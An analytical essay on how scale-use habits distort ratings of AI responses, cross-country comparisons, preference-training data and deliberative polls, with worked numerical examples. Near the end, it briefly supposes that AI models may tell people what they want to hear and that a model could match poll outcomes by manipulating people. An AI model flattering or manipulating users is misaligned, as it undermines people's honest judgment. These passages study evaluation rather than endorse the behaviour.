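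## Normalization tried on ratings of AI output

The studies below had no calibration questions, so they had to use the ratings alone to separate how participants used the scale from what they thought, or leave the two mixed. How much this matters depends on whether a study was ranking AI models, comparing countries or producing training data.

### Ranking 21 models and comparing countries

Kirk and colleagues collected PRISM's ratings in November and December 2023. They asked each of the 1,500 participants to have two conversations on any subject, two on a subject that reflected their values, and two on a controversial subject. The 8,011 conversations with 21 models produced 68,371 ratings, or about 46 per person.

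That is enough to calculate a mean and a standard deviation for each participant, but the ratings were given under different conditions. Different models wrote the opening replies, and whichever one was rated highest then wrote both replies in every later turn. Those later replies were more alike, and their ratings were closer together. Ratings from later turns make up roughly 56% of the total, and some participants had much longer conversations than others.

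Suppose two participants both rate the opening replies 90, 70, 50 and 30, and rate the two replies in each later turn 92 and 88. The first participant has one later turn and the second has four. The reply they both rated 70 gets a z-score of 0 for the first participant and −0.50 for the second, even though they use the scale identically and agree about every reply. A researcher who wants z-scores from PRISM should therefore calculate each person's mean and standard deviation from the opening turns only.

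One common check on a normalization is whether it changes the order of the models. Kendall's tau measures this as the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 1.0 means the rankings agree on every pair, which for 21 models is 210 pairs. Such a result would be good evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on the normalization, but the normalization could still change other results completely, as in this invented example with three models.

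| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Country average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A, raw | 80 | 70 | 60 | 70 |
| Country B, raw | 60 | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| Country A, mean-centered | 10 | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| Country B, mean-centered | 10 | 0 | −10 | 0 |

The raw and centered ratings rank the models identically, so tau is 1.0. But country A is 20 points above country B in the raw ratings and level with it after centering.

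Rankings of models are stable because both lenient and strict participants rate every model. If the software assigned the models at random, about 1,000 of PRISM's participants rated each model in an opening turn, and their personal offsets largely cancel out. Most country averages come from far fewer people. In *PLURAL*, a paper on another multicountry dataset, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) count only nine PRISM participants from India, nine from Japan, and one each from Brazil and Malaysia. A single reply usually has only one rating, because a model wrote it for one participant. The table shows how much error personal offsets would cause if their standard deviation were 8 points, as in Benjamin and colleagues' American sample.

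| What the researcher estimates | Participants who rated it | Typical error from offsets |
|---|---|---|
| One model's average rating | About 1,000 | 0.3 points |
| India's average rating | 9 | 2.7 points |
| The score of one reply | 1 | 8 points |

A rating habit that everyone in a country shares would add to the error in that country's average. So a researcher can trust PRISM's ranking of models, but that is no reason to trust its country averages or a reward model fitted to its raw scores.

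Kirk and colleagues also expect some noise within each person's ratings, because placing a slider takes more thought than choosing between two replies. Ratings of two identical replies would reveal this noise, but the average gap between them can be a poor threshold for deciding which ratings count as tied. Suppose 80 out of 100 such pairs differ by 2 points and the other 20 differ by 40, perhaps because the participant's attention lapsed. The median gap is 2 and the mean is 9.6. A threshold of 10 points, close to the mean, would discard many of careful raters' real preferences and still count the 40-point errors as preferences.

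Any threshold would also turn more of the pairs from later turns into ties, because ratings are closer together in those turns. Opening turns already supply most of the pairs, and they would then supply even more of the remaining preferences.

### Z-scores in machine translation

Machine translation researchers have used within-person z-scores for longer. In *Continuous Measurement Scales in Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2013), Graham, Baldwin and colleagues had crowdworkers rate translations on a continuous scale and standardized each worker's scores. The workers agreed more with one another after standardization. That is useful if the aim is a consistent ranking, but it doesn't show that standardization removed only differences in how workers used the scale, because removing real differences of opinion can also increase agreement.

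The field's annual competition also later used z-scores, and Knowles's 2021 study found that the z-scores could make the competition's rankings unstable. Some evaluators instead ask professionals to mark specific errors and rate how serious each one is, as in *Experts, Errors, and Context*. Raters can still be strict or lenient about what counts as an error, but another person can check each marked error.

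This experience is a weak precedent for an international consultation. The competition ranks systems separately for each pair of languages, which doesn't require comparing how much raters in different countries like translations. A z-score can work well for ranking systems this way and still be useless for comparing countries.

### A country effect that had to disappear

Spanio, Zampini and colleagues (2026) used z-scores for the second purpose in *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste—sound correspondences in AI-generated music*, which tested whether people can hear a taste in music. A model generated short clips from prompts for sweet, sour, bitter or salty music. In an online experiment, 361 people in Argentina, Italy and Japan rated clips from 1 to 5 on 12 descriptors: the four tastes, six emotions, "hot" and "cold". Each person gave 36 ratings.

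| | Argentina | Italy | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 104 | 117 | 140 |
| Average rating | 1.98 | 1.97 | 2.69 |
| Share of ratings at 1 or 5 | 48% | 47% | 26% |
| Standard deviation of one person's ratings | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.17 |

Spanio and colleagues found that country had a partial eta squared of 0.069 in the raw ratings. Partial eta squared is the variation a factor accounts for, divided by the sum of that variation and the variation the whole model leaves unexplained. After they converted each person's ratings to z-scores, the value fell below 0.001. They concluded that most of the difference in rating level between the countries came from how people used the scale.

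But the country effect would have vanished whatever caused it, because within-person z-scores average zero in every country. It would have vanished even if Japanese listeners had used the scale exactly as everyone else did and had really heard more sweetness, sadness and heat in the clips. Spanio and colleagues' interpretation of the vanished effect conflicts with their methods section, where they acknowledge that z-scores remove differences in level and spread by design and that only the interactions are informative.

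In the same analysis, people with different amounts of musical experience also gave different average ratings, and the F statistic for that difference fell from 31.62 to 0.03 after standardization. By the same reasoning, musicians and non-musicians would differ only in how they use the scale, but training could easily change what someone hears in a piece of music.

The two measures of response style don't settle the question either. Spanio and colleagues measure acquiescence as the average of a person's 36 ratings, so Japan's higher acquiescence is the same thing as the country effect. Their measure of extreme responding counts 1s and 5s together, but the averages in the table limit how many can have been 5s. Even if every answer from 2 to 4 in Argentina and Italy had been a 2, at most about 12% of all answers there could have been 5s, so at least three-quarters of the extreme answers were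 1s.

A rating of 1 for "salty" may just mean that the clip didn't sound salty. The high share of end answers in Argentina and Italy could therefore reflect many descriptors that people thought didn't apply, rather than a taste for extreme answers. Japanese participants might have avoided the bottom of the scale out of habit, or heard faint traces of more of the qualities. Either would produce a higher average and fewer end answers. Their ratings also varied more, even though they used the ends less, which doesn't fit ordinary midpoint responding because that usually narrows the spread.

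There is some evidence that participants in different countries used the scale differently. Japanese participants gave higher ratings for both positive and negative emotions, whereas people who only found the music happier should have rated it lower on sadness. This makes a general habit of giving higher ratings plausible, though people can also hear mixed feelings in music. However, about two-thirds of the Japanese participants had no musical experience, compared with about a third in each of the other countries, and they were on average 15 years younger than the Argentine participants. The analysis adjusts for musical experience but not for age.

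### What the surviving interactions can show

The countries' patterns of ratings across descriptors differed about as much after standardization as before. The interaction between country and descriptor had a partial eta squared of 0.026 before standardization and 0.028 after it. The three-way interaction, which measures whether the prompt's effect on each descriptor differs by country, went from 0.016 to 0.018. The z-score formula doesn't determine the size of either interaction, so these results are informative.

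Mean-centered ratings can't be used to tell which descriptor people in different countries hear differently. Suppose Japanese listeners hear more fear in every clip and agree with everyone else about the other 11 descriptors. If their fear ratings are 1.2 points higher, their average across all 12 descriptors rises by 0.1. Subtracting that average lowers their other ratings by 0.1, so they seem to hear slightly less of everything except fear.

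Uneven use of the scale can also create an interaction. Suppose two listeners agree that one descriptor doesn't fit a clip, another fits slightly and a third fits very well. The first listener rates them 1, 2 and 5. The second listener never gives a 1, so she rates them 2, 2 and 5.

| | Doesn't fit | Fits slightly | Fits very well |
|---|---|---|---|
| First listener's z-scores | −0.80 | −0.32 | 1.12 |
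| Second listener's z-scores | −0.58 | −0.58 | 1.15 |

The listeners now appear to disagree about the first two descriptors. This is a realistic worry for the music study because at least 36% of the ratings in Argentina and Italy were 1s, and Japanese participants may have avoided that rating.

Comparing clips within each country gives the most convincing evidence of a difference in perception. Spanio and colleagues measured the acoustic roughness of the clips and correlated it with how sour or bitter people found them.

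| Correlation with roughness | Argentina | Italy | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sour | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Bitter | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.29 |

Rough clips sounded bitter to Argentine listeners, sour to Italian ones and somewhat bitter and sour to Japanese ones. Shifting or stretching all of a country's ratings can't produce this pattern, because it would leave every correlation unchanged. The differences between Argentina and Italy are a little more than twice their standard errors, so they are probably not due to chance. But each clip had only about ten raters across all three countries, and participants answered in their own language. The Spanish and Italian words for "sour" and "bitter" may cover somewhat different ranges of taste, which would produce the same pattern even if everyone heard the same thing.

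The study also included a direct comparison, which needs no normalization. Participants heard one clip from the original model and one from a version trained further on tastes, then moved a slider toward the clip they preferred. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average preference for the further-trained version was 0.43 points above neutral in Argentina, 0.47 above in Italy and 0.15 below in Japan, though the Japanese result was not clearly different from neutral.

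A habit of staying near the middle could shrink a preference but couldn't reverse it. If Japanese participants had shared the Argentine preference but halved their distances from the midpoint, their average would have been about 0.2 above neutral, which is higher than the upper end of Japan's 95% confidence interval (about 0.15). Scale use could therefore explain the gap only if Japanese participants compressed their ratings on this slider by more than half. But their ratings on the other task were more spread out than any other group's.

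### Extreme answers and measured alignment

Scale use can also affect studies in which the AI model answers the questions. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, gave ten language models questions from the European Social Survey and compared the answers with those of 50,116 people in 30 countries. For one question, the alignment between a person and a model is

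1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of possible answers.

They average this over all the questions, and a higher score means a person's answers are closer to the model's. The formula treats the steps on a scale as equal and uses the raw answers, so a person's response style affects their score. The table shows the effect on a five-point question, first for a model that answers 4 and then for an imaginary one that always answers 3.

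| Person's answer | Alignment with a model that answers 4 | Alignment with a midpoint model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Someone who changes her answer from 4 to 5 out of habit becomes less aligned with both models, although she is still on the same side of the question as the first model. Her alignment with the midpoint model depends only on how extreme her answers are, because its answers are neutral. This makes the midpoint model a good baseline.

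Wightman and colleagues calculated this baseline for social groups, such as those based on age and income, and found that the groups differed in how extreme their answers were. The pattern didn't match the real models' alignment well enough to explain the main results. Individuals who gave more extreme answers clearly had lower alignment with two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral Large. In the main text, Wightman and colleagues instead name Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large as the models that tend to choose the middle of the scale.

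These three models also had the highest overall alignment on the questions that every model answered, from 0.70 to 0.75, while GPT-5.5 had 0.58. Part of that lead may come from avoiding strong positions, because on a five-point question a model that answers 3 can never score below 0.6, while one that answers 5 can score as low as 0.2. A high score therefore doesn't necessarily show that a model shares people's values.

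The baseline is harder to apply to comparisons between countries because Wightman and colleagues report it by social group, not by country. The largest gap in average alignment was 0.09, between Sweden and Bulgaria. With a midpoint model and five-point questions, a gap of that size would arise if Bulgarians' answers were on average 0.45 points further from the middle than Swedes', which is a large but possible difference in response style.

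Other results suggest that extreme answering isn't the main cause of the differences between countries. These differences followed a similar pattern for models that didn't favor middle answers. Country also explained 27.8% of the variation in people's alignment with Claude Opus 4.6 but only 7.3% with Mistral Large, although extreme answers lowered alignment with both. If response style caused the differences between countries, the two figures should have been closer.

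Researchers could subtract each person's alignment with the midpoint model from their alignment with the real one, as in the last column of the table. In the example, a 4 and a 5 then count equally, and so do a 1 and a 2. This removes the penalty for extreme answers, but it also removes real strength of opinion and treats a neutral person like an opponent. If the model answers 5 instead, a 4 and a 5 no longer count equally. The adjustment is therefore better used to check the original scores than to replace them.

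### From survey answers to preference pairs

Agarwal and colleagues built the PLURAL dataset by turning survey answers directly into training data. They took 100 people from each of 20 countries in the Integrated Values Survey, which combines two long-running surveys of values, and kept 41 groups of questions about how people should live or behave. For each person and group of questions, they gave a language model the person's demographic details and answers. The model wrote five triplets, each with a question the person might ask an AI model, a response they should prefer and a response they should reject. A language model then expanded the responses while keeping their positions the same.

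Neither step adjusts for response style. The instructions tell the model to "take sides" and argue strongly for each position, so slight agreement can produce much the same training data as complete agreement. As in any binary comparison, this prevents people who choose extreme answers from having more influence. It also turns weak opinions into firm ones, including opinions that a person may have expressed only out of habit.

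Acquiescence is a more serious problem in PLURAL's data than in ordinary pairwise data, where a participant's offset cancels out. A PLURAL triplet contains two responses, but it can start from a participant's rating of a single statement, in which case the offset remains.

Suppose a question asks whether something is justifiable, from 1 for "never" to 10 for "always", and the language model treats 6 or more as approval. A participant whose real view is 5 adds one point out of habit and answers 6. The preferred response in her triplets then defends the practice when it should have argued against it. If 20 of a country's 100 participants hold that view and share the habit, the habit reverses 100 triplets for this question alone.

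Some groups of questions partly protect against a participant's habit of giving high ratings. When participants rate the importance of family, work and leisure together, the habit doesn't change which one they rate highest, and the language model can use that order. This helps only if the triplet involves a choice between the rated items, such as family and work. A triplet about whether work matters at all would still depend on the level of one rating.

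Agarwal and colleagues tested whether differences between countries survived the conversion. With 500 people from five countries, a statistical classifier identified a person's country 89.4% of the time from their survey answers and 78.0% of the time from a numerical summary of their triplets. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The triplets therefore retain information about country, but that information may not be about values. The classifier treated every possible answer as a separate feature, so a national habit of choosing "strongly agree" over "agree" would have helped it as much as a difference in opinion. The drop to 78.0% could reflect a loss of response style, real opinion or both.

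A more direct test would be to generate some triplets twice, once from the raw answers and once after adjusting each person's answers for a response-style index based on unrelated questions. The organizers could then count how often the preferred response changes. Acquiescence matters little for this dataset if the preferred response rarely changes. If it changes often in some countries, they could leave out the answers closest to the middle of the scale, since a small offset can reverse those.

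Tests of models trained on PLURAL are somewhat reassuring. Agarwal and colleagues trained a separate model for each of five countries and had an AI judge score its answers from 1 to 7 on nine cultural dimensions. Compared with scores from an earlier survey of managers, training reduced the average error by 15.7% for Japan and up to 27.7% for India. But the AI judge and the managers in each country may use the seven-point scale differently, which could make a model look closer to a country or further from it.

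Their second test avoided that problem by asking people in India, Brazil and Japan which of two responses was more typical of values in their country. The estimated probability that participants chose the PLURAL-trained model's response over the original model's was 72% in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, though the result in Brazil could be due to chance. The prompts all came from the 36 on which the two models' automated scores differed most, so the advantage would probably be smaller on ordinary questions.

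## Ratings taken before and after deliberation

A deliberative poll compares each participant's ratings before and after discussion, so a constant habit of rating high or low cancels out. But deliberation can also change how a participant uses the scale, and then some of the recorded change isn't a change of opinion.

### Two surveys and a weekend of discussion

The political scientist James Fishkin devised deliberative polling in the 1980s. His Deliberative Democracy Lab, now at Stanford, runs such polls with Meta, which calls them Community Forums. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes the October 2023 forum, in which 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States considered 38 proposals about AI chatbots. Participants received briefing materials with arguments for and against each proposal. Over a weekend, they talked in small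 groups by video and put questions to panels of experts. Each country's participants met separately and spoke their own language. A control group of 1,108 people answered the surveys given before and after the deliberation but did not take part in it.

Most of the proposals used a scale from 0 ("strongly oppose") to 10 ("strongly support"), with 5 meaning "in the middle". Participants could also answer "don't know", which Chang and colleagues report separately from the middle. The separate reporting matters because deliberation turned many don't-knows into ratings. In Germany, the share who agreed that chatbots meant for information should be predictable rose from 63.2% to 75.0%, while don't-knows fell from 14.1% to 2.7%. Among people who gave an opinion, agreement rose only from about 74% to 77%.

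The average can also change even if nobody changes an earlier rating, because some people give a rating only in the second survey. Suppose 80 people rate a proposal 7 in both surveys, and 20 others answer "don't know" in the first and 4 in the second. The average falls from 7 to 6.4 if it includes everyone who gave a rating in each survey. Researchers can avoid this by calculating the change only for people who gave a rating both times and reporting the new ratings separately.

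The midpoint is harder to interpret. A participant may choose 5 before deliberation because they have hardly thought about the issue, then choose 5 again afterwards because they find the arguments evenly balanced. The recorded change would be zero.

### What changed in the forums

The table shows average ratings before and after the 2023 forum for five of the proposals. The numbers in brackets are the participants' change minus the control group's change, and an asterisk marks those statistically significant at the 5% level.

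| AI chatbots should... | Brazil | Germany | Spain | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| use past conversations even if the user isn't informed | 5.08 → 4.02 (−1.15*) | 4.14 → 3.23 (−0.46) | 5.04 → 4.34 (−0.49*) | 5.11 → 4.15 (−0.60*) |
| use them if the user is informed and can delete them | 7.95 → 8.27 (0.57*) | 7.60 → 7.84 (0.33) | 7.32 → 8.15 (0.99*) | 6.98 → 7.50 (0.51*) |
| be as humanlike as possible if the user is informed | 6.14 → 6.54 (0.24) | 5.91 → 5.96 (0.30) | 5.38 → 6.27 (0.70*) | 5.56 → 5.66 (−0.30) |
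| use data such as online activity to personalize | 7.01 → 6.73 (−0.16) | 4.04 → 3.92 (−0.11) | 5.74 → 5.88 (0.24) | 5.18 → 5.07 (−0.04) |
| offer friendly companionship only, not romance | 7.71 → 7.98 (0.32) | 8.23 → 7.94 (−0.43*) | 7.35 → 7.62 (0.24) | 7.50 → 7.55 (0.25) |

The control group's ratings also changed, which affects how to interpret some results. German participants' support for using past conversations without informing the user fell by 0.91 points after deliberation, but it also fell by 0.45 points in the control group, which did not deliberate. The largest German effect, 1.01 points, was on whether chatbots should rely mainly on sources from the user's national organizations. About half of that effect came from a fall in the control group's ratings. The control group had started 0.70 points higher, and chance differences between groups tend to shrink when participants rate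 again, so the true effect may be smaller.

The two groups were also not fully comparable. Only 39% of the people invited to deliberate took part, while 74% of the control group completed the second survey. In Germany, the groups' ratings already differed significantly on 13 of 36 proposals before the event. Across the four countries, 30 of the 144 comparisons with the control group were significant, when chance alone would produce about seven. So deliberation changed some ratings, but individual results near the significance threshold are less reliable.

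The gaps between countries were often much larger than the changes in ratings after deliberation. Brazil and Germany differed by about three points on personalization from online activity, both before and after. Chang and colleagues advise treating the forum as four independent deliberations. Comparing rating levels between countries would also require evidence that the scale works the same way in each one.

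The next forum, held in October 2024 in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, was about AI agents, which can act on a user's behalf. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* gives a sample of 887, but the lab's press release, *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, gives roughly 1,000. The control group had 1,033 people, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025). A research brief from CDDRL, the Stanford center that houses the lab, *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, reports that participants preferred agents that let users choose what the agent remembers. After deliberation, fewer participants agreed that people will feel less lonely with AI. In 2023, agreement with a similar statement had risen in Germany,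 Spain and the United States.

Several more deliberative polls followed in 2025. In October, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about people, as described in Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. In November, 503 people in India and the United States took part in an industry-wide forum on AI agents, which involved Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants were cautious about medical and financial uses but more open to them if a user had to approve the final step. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that people in both countries preferred agents tailored to their culture, as long as the agent asked users about their culture instead of guessing it from their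 location or language. Meta also lists a forum on wearable devices that month, with 550 participants in the same two countries. A June 2026 report by the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab covers the 319 American participants in the wearables forum, again with a control group.

### What a change in a rating can mean

Suppose Ines, an invented participant, rates the proposal that chatbots should use past conversations without informing the user. She gives it 6 before deliberation and 4 afterwards. There are at least four possible reasons:

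- She has a new opinion, because other participants persuaded her that privacy matters more than convenience.
- She has new knowledge, for instance about how long companies keep conversations.
- She understands the question differently. She first took "informed" to mean accepting the terms of service, and now takes it to mean a reminder during the chat.
- She has recalibrated the scale. Her view is the same, but having met people who strongly support the proposal, she no longer thinks her own mild approval deserves a 6.

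The first two reasons often occur together, and a deliberative poll is meant to produce both. Participants did learn something in 2023, when the share who could say what a chatbot "hallucination" is rose from 39.5% to 60.0% in Germany and from 25.3% to 32.7% in Brazil. The third reason is more awkward because participants are then answering a different question in each rating, though the second may be the one the organizers meant to ask, and only the fourth reason is purely an error.

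A control group can't separate these explanations. It removes the effects of news, the passage of time and answering the survey twice, but if discussion changes how people use the rating scale, that change still counts as an effect of deliberation.

Health researchers call this problem response shift. A patient who adapts to a chronic illness may rate her quality of life higher than before, even though her symptoms are the same. In 1999 Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz distinguished three forms: recalibration, a change in what matters most to the person, and a change in what she takes the concept to mean. In a poll on AI policy, a change in what matters most to a participant would usually count as a real change of opinion.

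The usual way to measure recalibration is the then-test. In the second survey, participants also rate how they felt at the time of the first, using their present standards. If Ines first gave 6, now gives 4, and says that by her present standards her earlier view was a 5, the calculation is

recalibration = 5 − 6 = −1

adjusted change = 4 − 5 = −1.

Half of her two-point drop would then be a change in how she uses the scale.

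The then-test relies on memory, which is a serious weakness for measuring opinions. In a 1973 study, George Goethals and Richard Reckman had high school students discuss school busing in groups designed to change their minds. Students who changed their views tended to remember their original opinions as close to their new ones. If Ines really moved from 6 to 4 but remembers having always been near 4, the then-test shows no change of opinion and two points of recalibration. The error can also go the other way if she believes that a weekend of discussion must have changed her and overestimates how much.

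Giving the then-test to the control group too would help check for memory errors, since people who haven't deliberated should reproduce their first ratings if they remember them correctly. Organizers could also have everyone rate the same calibration vignettes in both surveys, which doesn't require participants to remember an old opinion. Showing people their earlier ratings would make it easier for them to keep to one standard, but it might encourage them to stick to their first answer. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) reports that participants in *America in One Room*, a 2019 deliberative poll of American voters, didn't see their earlier answers.

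### Normalizing two surveys

A normalization that works within one survey can hide real changes between two surveys or create false ones. In the first case below, a participant raises every rating by one point. In the second, she changes her mind about only the first proposal.

| | Before | After, all up one point | After, only the first changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 4, 6, 8 | 5, 7, 9 | 7, 6, 8 |
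| Z-scores, each survey separately | −1, 0, 1 | −1, 0, 1 | 0, −1, 1 |
| Z-scores, first survey's mean and spread | −1, 0, 1 | −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | 0.5, 0, 1 |

Standardizing each survey separately hides the first participant's change, just as centering each round hid Ben's. It also makes the second participant seem to have turned against the middle proposal, though she rated it 6 both times. Using the first survey's mean and standard deviation for both surveys avoids these mistakes.

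However, with that method, anything unusual about a participant's first ratings affects the measured change. A participant who first rates three proposals 5, 5 and 6 has a standard deviation of 0.58, so a one-point rise counts as 1.7 standard deviations, compared with 0.5 for the participant in the table. People who knew little about the issue may have stayed near the middle at first, which would make their changes look very large. For country averages, it is safer to leave the changes in points or divide them all by the same number.

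In Spain in 2023, participants' ratings rose by about a quarter of a point on average across the 34 proposals that used the scale from "oppose" to "support", while the control group's hardly changed. Centering each survey separately would subtract that quarter point from every change. The 0.83-point rise in support for conversations that users can delete would shrink to about 0.57, and the 0.70-point fall in support for using conversations without informing the user would grow to about 0.96.

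Whether to remove the general rise depends on its cause. Spanish participants may have become more positive about AI, since the share who thought it had a positive impact rose from 65.8% to 74.6%. But they also raised their ratings of two nearly opposite proposals. Support for limiting chatbots to friendly companionship rose from 7.35 to 7.62, and support for letting informed users have romantic relationships with them rose from 4.11 to 4.41. A stronger tendency to agree would produce that pattern. The evidence for such a tendency is weak, because neither rise was statistically significant and the control group's rating of the second proposal rose too. I would keep the general rise in the results and report it separately, so that readers can subtract it if they think it is an artifact.

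### Countries that start near the top

On a scale that ends at 10, participants who rate a proposal 10 before deliberation can't rate it higher afterward, even if they come to favor it more. Suppose deliberation makes everyone in two countries two points more favorable to a proposal. In country A, half the participants start at 8 and half at 10, while in country B everyone starts at 6. The average rating rises by only one point in country A but by two in country B, although opinions shifted equally in both.

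| | Before | After | Change | Share of the possible rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 9 | 10 | 1 | 100% |
| Country B | 6 | 8 | 2 | 50% |

Measured in points, people in B seem to have changed twice as much as people in A. Some researchers instead divide the change by the distance left to the top of the scale, and then people in A seem to have changed twice as much as people in B. Neither method is right, because the ratings don't show how far the people already at 10 would have moved if the scale went higher.

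The highest starting average for any proposal in the 2023 forum was 8.23, in Germany, for limiting chatbots to friendly companionship, but many individuals may still have started at 10. In a country where people choose the ends of the scale more readily, more of them will start at 10 with no room to move up, so deliberation will seem to have less effect on supporters there. Organizers can at least publish the share of participants who started at each end. A model with cut-points can estimate changes in opinion that the scale can't record, but only by assuming how opinions beyond the end of the scale are distributed.

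### From policy ratings to training data

Developers might want to train models on what people think after deliberation. Neither AI study in this section does so, and it is unclear whether any developer has. Meta says it will report how the forums affect its decisions, but product decisions don't require a reward model. A developer who wanted to train one could use the ratings in three obvious ways, which Ines's answers can illustrate.

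| Proposal about past conversations | Before | After | Rank after | Change as weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use them without informing the user | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Use them if the user is informed | 7 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Use them if the user is informed and can delete them | 8 | 9 | 1 | 1 |

Ranking the proposals removes Ines's offset and any general recalibration between the surveys. But she ranks them in the same order before and after deliberation, so the training data would not show that she moved from mildly supporting the first proposal to mildly opposing it. Ranking also makes sense only for proposals that are alternatives. If she gives 8 to citing the World Health Organization and 5 to sounding human, a developer can't tell from this which of two replies is better, because a reply can do both.

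Using the ratings taken after deliberation as targets preserves the difference between support and opposition, but also every difference in how people and countries use the scale. If a developer pooled the four countries, the target for personalizing from online activity would be an average that includes Brazil's 6.73 and Germany's 3.92, and the weights would determine how much each country's participants counted.

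Weighting by the change in ratings is the worst of the three. It gives the second proposal no weight because Ines supported it all along. Chang and colleagues stress that opinions people still hold after hearing the counterarguments count as considered judgments too. Weighting by change would also favor topics people knew little about at first and give too little weight to proposals that started near the top of the scale.

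With any of these methods, the developer still has to turn ratings of policies into judgments of responses. Suppose a user asks for a dinner recipe, and the chatbot leaves out peanuts because she mentioned an allergy last month. This breaks the rule Ines supports unless the chatbot had told the user that it remembers conversations, which may not be clear from the reply alone. Two people who both rate the rule 9 could disagree about this case. Ines might also prefer a tasty recipe that breaks the rule to a bad one that follows it. PLURAL used a language model to turn survey answers about values into pairs of responses. The developer could do the same here, but then the model's output would determine how the rule applies in practice. It would be better to have participants compare some actual responses after they deliberate, and check that their choices fit their ratings.

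Developers might also ask a language model to predict how people would change their minds, instead of asking the people themselves. Wali and Tayyab tested this by giving models the demographic profiles of 526 participants in *America in One Room*, along with balanced briefings. On questions about the opposing party, such as whether its supporters think clearly, the real participants became 0.21 points less hostile on a scale from 0 to 10. The personas played by GPT-5.1 became 0.50 points more hostile. Those played by Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B became less hostile, but by five to seven times as much as the real participants, and those played by DeepSeek V3 hardly changed. When the briefings were about pasta, gardening and chess, GPT-5.1 and Gemini each reported a 0.75-point drop in hostility. So part of the apparent response to the arguments may come from simply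 asking the model again.

### Which answers should count

The case for using post-deliberation ratings is that participants by then know more, have heard the other side and are less likely to answer "don't know". This case seems strongest for rules about things users can't easily see, such as what happens to their data, because a person who has never thought about stored conversations can hardly have a settled preference about them.

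One argument against relying on the second ratings is that most chatbot users haven't deliberated, so their ordinary reactions are probably a better guide to whether they will like a reply. Organizers also influence deliberation considerably, because they choose the proposals, briefing materials and experts. For the 2023 forum, Meta chose the countries, although an advisory committee checked the briefing materials. Fewer than one in ten of the people YouGov first interviewed took part, and weighting by age, gender and education can't guarantee that the others would have changed their minds in the same way. A survey taken right after the event also can't show whether the changes last. Developers who give priority to the second ratings should therefore publish the first ones too, especially where the two would lead to different rules.

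### Poll results as a standard for AI influence

In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) use deliberative polls to judge how AI models influence people, rather than what the models should say. They propose that a model's influence is more likely to be benign if talking with it changes people's opinions in the same direction as a fair deliberation does. This test doesn't require agreement on which opinions are correct.

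The study included 4,088 Americans, who each received a set of proposals on one of 12 topics. The 65 proposals came from four American polls, including the US part of the 2023 Meta forum. Three-quarters of the participants discussed their topic with one of six models, such as GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4, and the rest talked to a model about travel. Everyone rated their proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation.

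Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the conversations with AI. This association was statistically significant for the questions about chatbots (p = 0.01) and American politics (p = 0.02), but it did not appear among people who had talked about travel. The six models had very similar effects, even though participants found some much more enjoyable and convincing than others.

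Individual ratings moved by an average of 1.30 points on the chatbot questions and 0.94 on the political ones. Some of this movement is noise. If each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, two ratings of an unchanged opinion will differ by about 1.1 points on average. Hewitt and colleagues compared the average change for each question, which removes most of this noise.

A correlation between average changes also isn't affected if everyone's ratings rise by the same amount after deliberation, so it can't detect a model that pushes people toward approving of everything. Suppose the average ratings of three proposals change by −1, 0 and 1 in the poll, and by 0, 1 and 2 after people talk to a model. The correlation is perfect, even though the model raised the rating of a proposal that deliberation left unchanged and didn't lower the rating of one that deliberation made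 less popular. A developer should therefore also look at the size and direction of the changes.

The polls are a noisy benchmark. In the US part of the Meta forum, only 4 of the 36 changes differed significantly from the control group's, so many of the changes could be partly due to chance. Hewitt and colleagues point out that this noise probably makes the association look weaker than it is.

AI conversations and deliberation also had different effects on disagreement. The standard deviation of people's ratings fell by 0.13 points in the polls but rose by about 0.1 after the AI conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the rise may have happened because models tell people what they want to hear, but they didn't test this. Ratings would also spread out if people became more willing to use the ends of the scale, and the rise was not clearly different from the control group's (p = 0.07).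 The gap between Democrats' and Republicans' average ratings, which is harder to explain by random error, shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but did not shrink after the conversations.

Hewitt and colleagues don't want developers to train models to score well on the benchmark, because a model could match the polls' results by manipulating people, or depart from them by giving people better information than the briefing materials did. They also acknowledge that all their data come from the United States and that the benchmark's ideal of deliberation has Western liberal roots. One country's results may not suit another. In the 2023 forum, support for making chatbots as humanlike as possible, if the user is informed, rose after deliberation by 0.90 points in Spain but only 0.10 in the United States. A model that shifted Spanish users' ratings by the American amount would fall well short of the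 Spanish result.
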